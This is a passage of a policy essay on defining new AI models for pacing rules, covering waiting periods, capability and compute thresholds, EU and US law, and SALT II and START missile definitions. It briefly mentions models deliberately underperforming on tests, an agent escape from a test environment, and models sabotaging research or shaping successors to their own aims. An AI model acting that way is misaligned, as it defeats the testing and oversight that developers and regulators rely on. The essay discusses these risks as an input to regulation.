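Testers also have to decide whether to leave safeguards on. OpenAI measured Astra's highest cyber scores on a version that customers can't obtain, without the safeguards it uses in production. That is the right way to judge the weights, because a thief could run them without any safeguards, but it is less informative about the public product.

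Companies normally want high scores, so they may publish only their best results. Epoch tries to offset this by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Companies can also train a model to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is. Under a pacing rule, a company close to a boundary would prefer a low score. It could make the model deliberately underperform or put little effort into elicitation, and an outsider might struggle to tell whether that lack of effort was deliberate or the testing was just rushed. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge.

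To detect deliberate underperformance on AI research tasks, the AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning the model on such tasks, since a little training may bring out an ability the model already has. The group also proposes automated auditors that would review the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. Both checks require access from inside the company, so a public leaderboard could not enforce a capability rule by itself.

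Private tests would make it harder to train for the benchmark, but would also make it less transparent. Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI with both internal and external benchmarks, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Outsiders can't reproduce a score that depends on internal tests, and five points on Anthropic's version may not equal five on Epoch's.

### Before training and after it

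Before training, a laboratory can only forecast a model's score. Epoch's trend for 3 September 2026 put the next record model at 165.3, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra came out that day and scored 167, so the forecast was good. However, the boundary at 166.71 was also well inside the interval, so the model could plausibly have scored on either side of it. OpenAI knew more about its model than anyone could infer from the trend, but a regulator who had to approve the training run might not have.

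Testing checkpoints during the run would give some warning, but a checkpoint from pretraining may score far below the finished model. The laboratory may also have spent most of the money by the time test results raise concern. Compute is therefore a better basis than capability for deciding whether to permit a training run.

Capability is a better basis for permission to use a model, because testers can examine the finished weights before the laboratory uses the model. The AI Futures Project mentions a rule that would allow AI research to use only models below a certain ECI score, though it considers this more complicated than a rule based on a model's age. The cap would apply regardless of the model's name, ancestry or training budget. It would not remove the risks created by building the model. Someone could still steal the weights, or the model could escape from a test environment, as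 the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

Despite these ambiguities, capability is more closely related to risk than a model's name, ancestry or compute. A model is dangerous because of what it can do, and the other measures are useful only as far as they help predict that. A rough measure of capability may well be better than an exact measure of one of these loosely related properties.

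Much of the ambiguity also comes from trying to measure general progress. A threshold in one domain can be less ambiguous, because testers would check whether a model can do something specific, such as break into a well-defended network without human help, rather than whether it is five points better overall. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses thresholds of this kind, and the company judged that Astra had reached Critical, its highest level for cybersecurity.

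A threshold like this needs no reference model or common unit of capability. It stays the same when Epoch refits its index or a competitor releases a model. The parties can set it by identifying the harm they want to prevent and the abilities that would make that harm likely. Measurement error matters less if models score far from the threshold. For instance, a threshold of 75 percent on SRE-Bench would separate Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol whether testers allowed one attempt or four.

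Domain thresholds rely on benchmarks, which are only proxies for the real danger, so someone has to judge whether success on the test would carry over to a real attack. A list of thresholds also misses any danger its drafters didn't think of, whereas a general index might at least show that something had changed.

Each threshold can also mark only one capability step. Astra has already reached the top of OpenAI's cyber scale, so a successor far better at hacking would still be at the same level. The threshold can trigger tests and safeguards for that successor, but it can't space out further progress unless OpenAI adds higher levels and decides how far apart to set them.

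## Waiting periods counted from the end of training

A rule can also set a waiting period that starts when a model's training ends. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for new models that advance the frontier. During that time, it will not use such a model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* calls the rule experimental, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

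According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away. In AI, the chain reaction would be recursive self-improvement. The wait also gives people time to study a model before it helps build another.

Some evidence suggests that this feedback has begun. In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that AI doing AI research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Losing all of that extra help would cut Anthropic's pace by about 40 percent, from 2 times the old rate to 1.2 times. A waiting period would cut it by less, because researchers could still use slightly older models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

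### Two longer waits

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies wait at least a set number of months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, a nine-month rule would have allowed only models that had finished training by the end of February 2026. OpenAI could have used GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out that month and has an ECI of 156. GPT-5.4 Pro came out in March, so it would have qualified only if its training had ended by the end of February, and its release date isn't enough to determine whether it had. GPT-6 Astra, which has an ECI of 167, would not have been allowed until some time in the first half of 2027.

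The 14-day wait is short compared with the time Anthropic has sometimes taken to release a model. According to a post by Amodei, cited by Tech Trenches, the company held Mythos back from February to June. A 14-day wait starting in February would have ended months before the public could use the model. Under the nine-month rule, by contrast, customers would probably get a model before its developer could use it for research. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage because society would have more time to respond to a model before it sped up AI research.

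### The units in Amodei's five principles

The waiting period is part of a larger plan. Amodei's second essay proposes five principles for AI legislation, and Freedom Bunker's summary shows that they apply to different things.

| Principle | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Each frontier training run, before it starts |
| Testing and auditing | Each release, which the testers could block |
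| Embedded evaluators | The company, continuously |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Each new model that advances the frontier |
| Pacing the frontier | The frontier as a whole |

Suppose a laboratory pretrains one base model, makes two finished models from it in sequence, and sells each under two names. It needs one risk assessment if "training run" means only pretraining, but three if post-training runs also count. It has made two releases if each model counts as one, or four if each name does. It must observe two waiting periods if each finished model outperforms every earlier model, but only one if the second does not.

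These differences are reasonable because each check comes when it can do some good. A risk assessment is most useful before the laboratory has spent the money, and a release test is most useful before customers have the model. However, nothing in the plan corresponds to a generation, and a law that used the word for all five principles would put most of the checks at the wrong time.

An OpenAI essay published the same day uses a different unit. Business Standard reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how far superintelligent systems can exceed human intelligence and to require safeguards before systems cross each of a series of thresholds. Those thresholds are capability steps measured against human ability instead of an earlier model.

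Anthropic may soon define its terms more fully. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company promised in its October roadmap to have a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

### Four phrases that need definitions

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the 14-day rule. The rule applies after the training of "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and rules out "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". At least four parts of this wording are ambiguous.

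**When training has ended.** Suppose that pretraining ends on 1 March, the main reinforcement-learning run ends on 1 May and a last round of safety fine-tuning ends on 20 May. A 14-day wait would end on 15 March, 15 May or 3 June, depending on which stage counts as the end of training. Counting from the end of pretraining would be useless, because the wait would be over before the model had learned most of its skills. Counting from the end of safety fine-tuning would give laboratories a reason to put off fixes, because a laboratory that fixed a flaw on day 13 would have to start waiting again. A drafter could count from the end of the main reinforcement-learning run and allow small safety patches afterwards, with a cap on how much compute they use.

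The wording also doesn't cover the time before training ends. A half-trained model may already be the laboratory's best research assistant. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because the training tasks can be real work. For example, a laboratory could have a model practice speeding up the laboratory's own training code, then keep the best answer.

**"Advances"** could mean any new record, or only a gain of a certain size. On Epoch's index, there were 18 new records between GPT-4 and Astra, but only six 5-point steps. A low threshold does little harm here, since a laboratory that waits unnecessarily loses only two weeks' use of one model.

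Which model the new one has to beat matters more. Suppose a laboratory's best research assistant scores 160. The laboratory finishes model A, which scores 168 and has to wait. Three days later it finishes model B, which scores 167. If A sets the frontier, B doesn't advance it, so the laboratory can use B at once and lose almost nothing by leaving A idle. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, closes this gap by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. B would then have to wait too, because 167 is far above 160. So would a small model distilled from A to get round the rule, if it kept most of A's ability.

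"The frontier" in Anthropic's wording could mean either the best model at any laboratory or each company's own best model. Under the first reading, a company in third place might never have to wait, even when its newest model could greatly speed up its own research. The second reading is better for this purpose because a feedback loop inside one company depends on that company's best model.

The term **"research"** clearly covers an engineer asking the new model to redesign a training method. It is less clear whether it covers a model that writes training text for its successor, grades the successor's answers or repairs the software that assigns jobs to chips. A company could call all of that production work. The AI Futures Project's version is broader, because it covers AI research that a model has "conducted or assisted", which would seem to include answering a single question from a researcher.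 A list of covered tasks would be clearer than either phrase, though it would need regular updating.

Anthropic's rule also depends on the purpose of the work, because it exempts safety work. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself where safety research ends and capability research begins. This is a serious problem because the same result can serve both. For example, a better method for catching a model that cheats on its training tasks makes the model safer, and probably makes the training more effective too. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate them because the company knows much more about its own work. It would still like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to exploit. It also suggests allowing only safety research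 that the company publishes. A company has little reason to disguise capability research as safety work if its competitors can read the results.

### Training that never ends

The hardest of the six test cases for this definition is a model whose weights change a little every day. Let e be the day on which training ends, and t the day on which a researcher wants to use the model. Anthropic's rule forbids capability research with the model if

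e ≤ t < e + 14

while the nine-month rule permits it only if

t ≥ e + 270

If training never ends, neither condition is ever met, so Anthropic's rule never forbids using the model and the nine-month rule never permits it. The rules differ in more than the length of the wait because Anthropic's specifies when use is forbidden and the nine-month rule specifies when it is allowed.

A drafter could instead treat every update as the end of one model's training and the start of another's. Then e always exists, but the waiting period restarts with each update. The latest version is never more than a day old, so it is always off limits, but the laboratory can still use a copy it saved two weeks ago.

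Under annawang's proposal, a laboratory must wait a set number of days after filing a checkpoint's hash with an auditor before using the checkpoint internally for anything beyond safety testing. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and nobody can recover the weights from the hash. The auditor can therefore confirm later that the model in use is the one whose hash the laboratory filed, without holding a copy of the model.

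Suppose the laboratory files a hash every Monday, starting on 4 January 2027, and the wait is 14 days. It can start using the first checkpoint on 18 January and the second on 25 January. From 18 January, the newest model it can use for research is always between 14 and 20 days old. Training continues throughout, because annawang doesn't count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use. Nobody has to decide when training ended, and the laboratory can't claim a date earlier than its filing.

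This has a drawback for models that learn as they work. The copy that assists researchers has to stay frozen, so anything it learns from them has to go into a later checkpoint, which then has its own waiting period. The model could keep notes in its harness instead, and the hash would not change however useful those notes became. Testers would also have two or three checkpoints to examine at any time. They could reasonably focus on what had changed since the previous week, although small changes can add up.

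The wait could also be counted from other dates. If it began with the first checkpoint of a long run, it would end before the run did. Starting it at a checkpoint that closely resembles the final model would let testers begin early, but someone would have to judge whether the finished model still resembled that checkpoint. A stricter rule would forbid training the next checkpoint until the previous one had completed its wait. annawang rejects this rule because laboratories would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because research on training methods would continue during the wait, so the next run could produce a larger jump.

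Under annawang's rule, a model family would be covered only after one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and only above an absolute minimum level of capability. Covering every checkpoint of every model would give the auditor too many harmless ones to review. A laboratory that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. The auditor could also release one named checkpoint early in an emergency, such as when only a newly patched model could stop a harmful one. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, including those that involve memory, long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to show up in more capable models.

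### How much a wait slows a serial loop

The effect of a waiting period is easiest to calculate if each model builds the next one and the laboratory does nothing else in the meantime. If building a model takes b days and the wait is w days, then

steps a year = 365 / (b + w)

| Wait | 90 days to build | 30 days to build | 1 day to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 12.2 | 365 |
| 14 days | 3.5 | 8.3 | 24.3 |
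| 60 days | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 270 days | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

A 14-day wait removes about one step in seven if building takes 90 days, but more than nine in ten if it takes one day. However fast building gets, a wait of w days allows at most 365 / w steps a year, which is about 26 for a 14-day wait and six for a 60-day wait. The best argument for waiting periods is that they hold progress back little while it is slow, and more as it speeds up. The AI Futures Project says much the same of its nine-month rule, and adds that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

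The right-hand column corresponds to Hammond's forecast that, once AI research is automated, there will be at least one leap a day as large as the 7.75 ECI points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6. The frontier now rises by about 14 points a year. If each step brought one such leap, a 14-day wait would still allow nearly 190 points a year, and a 60-day wait would allow about 46, more than three times the current rate. Keeping progress at 14 points a year would require a wait of about 200 days.

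Nobody has observed anything close to daily leaps. They would leave no time for new pretraining runs near today's scale, so they would have to come from post-training or from software around the model. It is unclear how long those could keep producing gains of that size, and the index might not measure such gains properly. Still, if Hammond is even roughly right, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would allow a leap about every two weeks, compared with one every six to seven months at the index's current rate.

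A waiting period, like a minimum gap between releases, limits the number of steps but not their size, so capping the pace would also require capping the gain per step.

### Why overlapping projects weaken the limit

In practice, laboratories keep building models during a waiting period. Suppose that building a model takes 30 days and the waiting period is 60 days. Models A, B and C are finished on days 0, 30 and 60. A becomes available for research on day 60 and helps to build D, which is finished on day 90. B becomes available on day 90 and helps to build E, which is finished on day 120.

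The laboratory has still finished a model every 30 days, or about 12 a year, as it would have without the rule. But under the rule, D had help from A instead of C. The laboratory in effect has three chains of models running in turn (A to D, B to E, C to F), and each chain still takes 90 days per step, as in the table. The waiting period therefore limits only how often a model's improvements can feed back into research.

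Output slows only to the extent that an older assistant is less useful. At the current rate of 14 ECI points a year, an assistant falls behind by about half a point in 14 days, 2.3 points in 60 days and 10 points in nine months. Half a point is trivial, but if progress were ten times faster, the assistant would fall more than five points behind in the same 14 days, which is a full step under some of the capability rules above.

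Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the overall effect with the AI Futures Project's most recent model of how AI might accelerate. They found that a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that the plan would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The exact figures depend on a speculative model of an event that has never happened, but the reason the delays are short is more robust, since it applies to any laboratory that has a nearly equal model to fall back on.

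An older assistant may be safer, even if it is almost as productive, because people have had longer to find its faults before it starts work. The AI Futures Project also argues that its rule would postpone the point at which models could sabotage AI research or shape the next model to serve their own aims. Much of this benefit depends on what happens during the wait. Fourteen days is enough to run standard tests, but probably not to find out how a model behaves in a month-long project.

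### Too short, or self-serving

Häggström argues that 14 days is far too short. After Amodei's September essay, he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After the second essay, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days of delay if the laboratory did nothing during them, and less if its projects overlapped, as Gould and Bostock's 37 days suggests. Häggström doesn't define a generation either, and if he meant something as small as a weekly checkpoint, there would be far more than six.

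According to The Straits Times, Amodei replied that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. That is true, and such a delay may be worth having as a first test of whether a company can follow this kind of rule at all. But this claim is much weaker than the one about control rods.

How long a wait should be depends partly on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei's position requires believing that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. If that belief is right, 60 or 90 days of careful testing per model might be enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States could not slow down for that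 long without an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one, so on his view even the nine-month rule is only a temporary measure.

Other critics think the proposal serves Anthropic's interests. An X user quoted by Freedom Bunker accused the company of missing its own schedule, presenting the delay as restraint and then asking the government to make competitors wait for it to catch up. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that established laboratories would write rules that only companies with many lawyers could follow. He also objected that Amodei had not said how to keep the regulator trustworthy. Tech Trenches noted that the essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading and that they rose about 7 percent that morning, but added that a change to MSCI's stock indexes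 that day could explain some of the rise.

The charge about catching up is more plausible if only a model that beats the whole industry triggers the wait. The leader alone would then lose 60 to 90 days each time, and Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company in second place would have a strong commercial reason to support the law and to keep its next model just below the industry's best. If every laboratory instead has to wait after each advance on its own best model, the wait applies to leaders and followers alike, so the rule would not help followers catch up.

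## How laws and treaties separate a new type from a modified one

A company that has to wait after every new model has a reason to call its next model an update. Other fields have the same problem, because many rules treat a new product more strictly than a changed version of an old one. AI law now needs to distinguish between the two as well. Arms-control negotiators and aviation regulators have done so for decades, with mixed results.

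### The European Union's lifecycle rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly the company that develops the model and offers it on the European market. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk. The provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

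The act does not specify when further training turns one model into another. The European Commission addresses this question in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but are the basis for its enforcement. The Commission acknowledges that distillation and merging make it difficult to distinguish one model from the next, so it interprets "model" broadly. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run and includes all later development by the same provider, before or after release. The law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that later training by the original provider therefore never creates a new model.

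This is close to defining a generation by its pretraining run, and it has the same weakness of counting DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V3.2 as one model. It is less clear whether Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would count as a new model. The Commission describes a large pretraining run as the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds a model's general capabilities, and K2.5's training on 15 trillion additional tokens might qualify as another one.

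The weakness matters little in the AI Act, because a provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk doesn't depend on the start of a new model. The provider has to do both continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. In a pacing agreement that required six months between models, the same definition would let a laboratory keep training one base model for years without having to wait.

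Other parts of the guidelines would be more useful to a drafter. A provider should estimate a model's total training compute before the large run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, so the law can apply before the model exists. A model can also count as on the market without being released, if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others. It is unclear whether research on the next model is such a process.

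### One large modification or three small ones

The Commission applies a different test when another company changes the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, the Commission uses compute. If C₀ is the training compute of the original model and M the compute of the modification, the line is at

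M > C₀ / 3

In the notation of the compute rules above, this is a step of k = 4/3, much smaller than the fourfold steps in Anthropic's early safety policies.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the line at 10²⁵ FLOP. Somebody then trains it further with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, either in one run or in three runs of 4 × 10²⁴.

| Who does the further training | Compute | Result under the guidelines |
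|---|---|---|
| The original laboratory, in one run or three | 1.2 × 10²⁵ in total | Still the same model |
| Another company, in one run | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | The company becomes a provider |
| Another company, in three runs | 4 × 10²⁴ each | Unclear |
| Three companies in turn, one run each | 4 × 10²⁴ each | No new provider, if each run counts separately |
| Three companies in turn, with the original compute secret | 4 × 10²⁴ each | All three become providers |

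The laboratory and an outside company could each produce identical weights with one large training run, but only the outside company would count as having made a new model. The rule treats them differently because it determines who must meet the duties, and the laboratory already has to meet them.

The guidelines have no rule for adding modifications together, which leaves a gap in how they treat the small runs. If one company does all three, a regulator could reasonably treat them as a single project, since the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. If three companies each do one and pass the result on, none of them exceeds the threshold, although the final model has had as much extra training as in the single large run.

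The result also depends on what "original model" means for the later companies. If each may compare its change with the version it received, the one-third threshold rises with every change, from 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.13 × 10²⁵ and then 1.27 × 10²⁵. Five successive changes, each using just under a third of the compute of the version before it, would multiply the total compute by (4/3)⁵, or about 4.2, without making any of the companies a new provider. Comparing every change with one fixed model would close this gap only if the rule also added the changes together.

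Secrecy by the original laboratory has the opposite effect, making the threshold three times stricter for everyone who builds on its model. If a company cannot know or estimate the original compute of a model with systemic risk, the Commission substitutes a third of the general threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each of the small runs exceeds that.

Measurement error can also decide the outcome. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 percent. If the reported figure is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10²⁵, and a third of it anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵. The single large run, at 1.2 × 10²⁵, could be above or below that third.

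The Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. In the formula 6 × N × D, the number of weights N stays the same when a company trains an existing model further, so using a third of the original compute means training on a third as much data as the original. If other companies had made these modifications, DeepSeek's V3.1, trained on about 6 percent more data than V3, would have been far below the one-third threshold, and Kimi K2.5, trained on 97 percent more than K2, would have been well above it.

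The case for setting the fraction at one third is weaker. The Commission expects few modifications to reach it at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports fine-tuning projects that quickly and materially changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. DeepSeek's R1 is a public example.

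The guidelines settle some questions about what compute to count. When a provider checks its model against the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, it must include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, even for samples it discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. It can leave out the compute that trained a teacher model, as well as evaluations and failed experiments whose results it threw away. Under these rules, the total for the 20-billion-weight student described earlier is 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student would therefore fall below the systemic-risk threshold even though it matches a 10²⁶ FLOP flagship, but the Commission could still designate it on other grounds.

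### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has no numerical test for modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report is due before or at the time of deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

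The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one that is broadly trained and adaptable) that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the National Law Review. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law doesn't cover a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but another 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would make it a frontier model. The law sets no numerical threshold for which further changes to a frontier model require a new report.

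The law lets companies decide when a modification is substantial. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that explains how it makes this decision. The advantage is that the people who write the definition understand the models, but a company could define the term so narrowly that it seldom has to report anything. The state must review the law's main definitions every year, but Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" as subject to this review.

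New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, started out with different definitions. The text that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million worth of compute to train, as well as models distilled from them using more than $5 million worth of compute. Amendments in 2026 brought the act's wording close to California's and, like California's law, it gives no figure for how much change is substantial. Drafters may still want to consider the 2025 distillation clause, because it names distillation directly and its lower threshold covers distilled models that cost far less to train than the originals.

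A vague trigger is tolerable in these laws because an unnecessary report takes only some staff time, so a company can report when in doubt. If the same words started a six-month wait, the company could lose a large part of a year's revenue from a new model, and its lawyers would argue over every update.

California's reporting rule for models used inside the laboratory does not depend on whether a model is new. Morrison Foerster notes that large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further and propose regulating companies instead of models. The rules could apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research or on compute reaches a set level. They argue that capabilities and risks increasingly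 come from the software around a model and the computing power that runs it, so a law based only on a model's properties will miss them. A minimum time between models would still require a definition of a new model, though a company-wide duty to test or report would not.

### One new missile for each side

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, an arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, in June 1979. The treaty capped the number of launchers and bombers on each side. It also directly restricted new types of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres.

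The full text is in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Each side could flight-test and deploy one new type of light ICBM before the treaty expired at the end of 1985. An ICBM was a new type if it differed from the missiles that had flown by 1 May 1979 in any one of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
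- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 percent

Throw-weight is the useful load: the warheads in their reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

This was in effect a pacing rule that allowed each side one new generation in six and a half years. Unlike most proposals for AI, it also limited how big an advance each new generation could be. A light ICBM could not weigh more, or carry a heavier load, than the heaviest light ICBM already in service, and the new type could carry at most ten warheads.

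The treaty also had to cover missiles still in development, because engineers adjust a design between test flights and the first missile they launch may differ from the one they deploy. A new type's stages and propellant had to stay the same from its first launch. Its length, diameter and weights could change until the 25th launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. Over the last twelve launches before that point, none of these values could vary by more than 10 percent. After it, a difference of more than 5 percent from the values fixed at that point was a breach. A pacing agreement could treat checkpoints similarly, by letting a model change freely during training and recording its measurements at a set point.

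Removing warheads or decoys from an existing type of missile did not make it a new type, even if the missile became more than 5 percent lighter. An AI rule would need a similar exception so that a laboratory could remove a dangerous ability from a model without starting a new generation.

The limit of one new type of ICBM per side was a compromise. The Carter administration had proposed banning new types entirely, and the Soviet side refused, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). The compromise allowed the American MX missile and one Soviet design. Ralph Earle, a US negotiator, later called it only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

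### Was the SS-25 new?

The Soviet Union began testing a ten-warhead missile, the SS-24, in October 1982 and declared it as its one new type. On 8 February 1983 it tested a single-warhead missile, the SS-25, from the same site. When US officials objected, the Soviet government replied that the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, a missile from the late 1960s, and therefore needed no permission.

Both missiles had three stages and solid fuel, so the dispute was about measurements. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25.

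It is possible to work out how wrong the US estimates would have had to be. Suppose that the Americans put the SS-13's throw-weight too low by a fraction x and the SS-25's too high by the same fraction. Then

estimated ratio = true ratio × (1 + x) / (1 − x)

The estimated ratio was 1.5, and the treaty allowed at most 1.05. The Soviet claim could still have been true if the two estimates behind the ratio were off by about 18 percent in opposite directions. Those are large errors, but a 5 percent rule is of little use to an inspector who can't exclude them.

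The older missile was harder to measure. The Federation of American Scientists, an independent research group, reported in March 1984 that Soviet officials questioned the US data on the SS-13 because its tests dated from a time of less effective surveillance. The treaty could have prevented this argument by recording the dimensions of every existing missile, but its agreed database listed only numbers of weapons, such as 1,398 Soviet ICBM launchers. The 5 percent rule therefore compared each new missile with a baseline that only the missile's owner knew, and the Soviet government would not disclose its missiles' specifications.

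US analysts had to rely on watching test flights and intercepting telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt this data except where encryption would impede verification. American officials admitted that deciding when encryption impeded verification was a "judgment call", and said that Soviet encryption was heaviest on the SS-25. *SALT Shakers*, an article from the period, explains that the rule was vague because both governments wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and because a more specific rule would have forced the United States to reveal what it could intercept.

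The United States made another charge that also depended on the throw-weight measurement. If a single-warhead missile had a device for aiming the warhead, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, so that nobody could quickly add more warheads. US officials put the SS-25's share at 40 to 50 percent. But if they had overestimated its throw-weight by 18 percent, an estimated share of 45 percent would actually have been 53 percent, and the missile would have complied.

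The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the SS-25 did not look like a probable violation unless the United States could demonstrate one of these differences. It suspected that Soviet officials had planned the SS-13 successor when they drafted the treaty, and regarded it as a loophole they could use. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* also called the treaty's definition imprecise. Reagan nonetheless cited the SS-25 as a violation in 1986, when he announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits. His defence secretary said the Soviet Union had already deployed 72 of them.

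The treaty left such disputes to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments had established in 1972. They could discuss compliance and "situations which may be considered ambiguous" there, but the commission could not rule on them. The US Senate had never ratified the treaty, so both governments were observing it only as a matter of policy.

The list of dimensions had a more basic fault, which better data would not have fixed, because it left out mobility and accuracy. The Soviet Union carried the SS-25 on trucks, which made it much harder to destroy in a first strike than a missile in a silo. To military planners, this was perhaps its most important feature. Either side could also have made an old missile far more accurate without creating a new type, while making it 6 percent longer, a harmless change, would have used up that side's allowance.

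### How START changed the definition

START, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1991, kept the idea of a list but changed the numbers. A difference in the number of stages or the type of propellant still made a missile new. The other tests became looser in most respects:

| Feature | SALT II | START |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
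| Diameter | More than 5% | 5% or more |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, together with a change of 5% or more in the length of the first stage |

The throw-weight rule now required two changes at once, and an inspector could check one of them by measuring the missile. Under START, a 50 percent increase in throw-weight alone would not have made the SS-25 a new type.

START improved the baseline even more than the test. Each side declared the technical data for its existing missiles, exhibited the missiles for the other side's inspectors to measure, and handed over recordings of telemetry from test flights. A new type had to differ from every type already declared. START listed the SS-13 and the SS-25 as separate existing types, which ended the old argument without deciding which side had been right.

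START also gave the two sides less to argue about, because it no longer limited each of them to one new type of light ICBM. Newness mainly affected how many warheads a missile counted as carrying. For a new type, that number had to be at least the largest number of reentry vehicles in any flight test. For a new single-warhead missile, it also had to be at least 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest reentry vehicle, rounded down. A missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and a 150-kilogram reentry vehicle would have counted as carrying at least two warheads, even if its owner had only ever fitted one. Rating an AI model by its score in the best available harness follows the same logic, since both rules count what the owner could do with the equipment rather than what it has done.

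### Derivative aircraft

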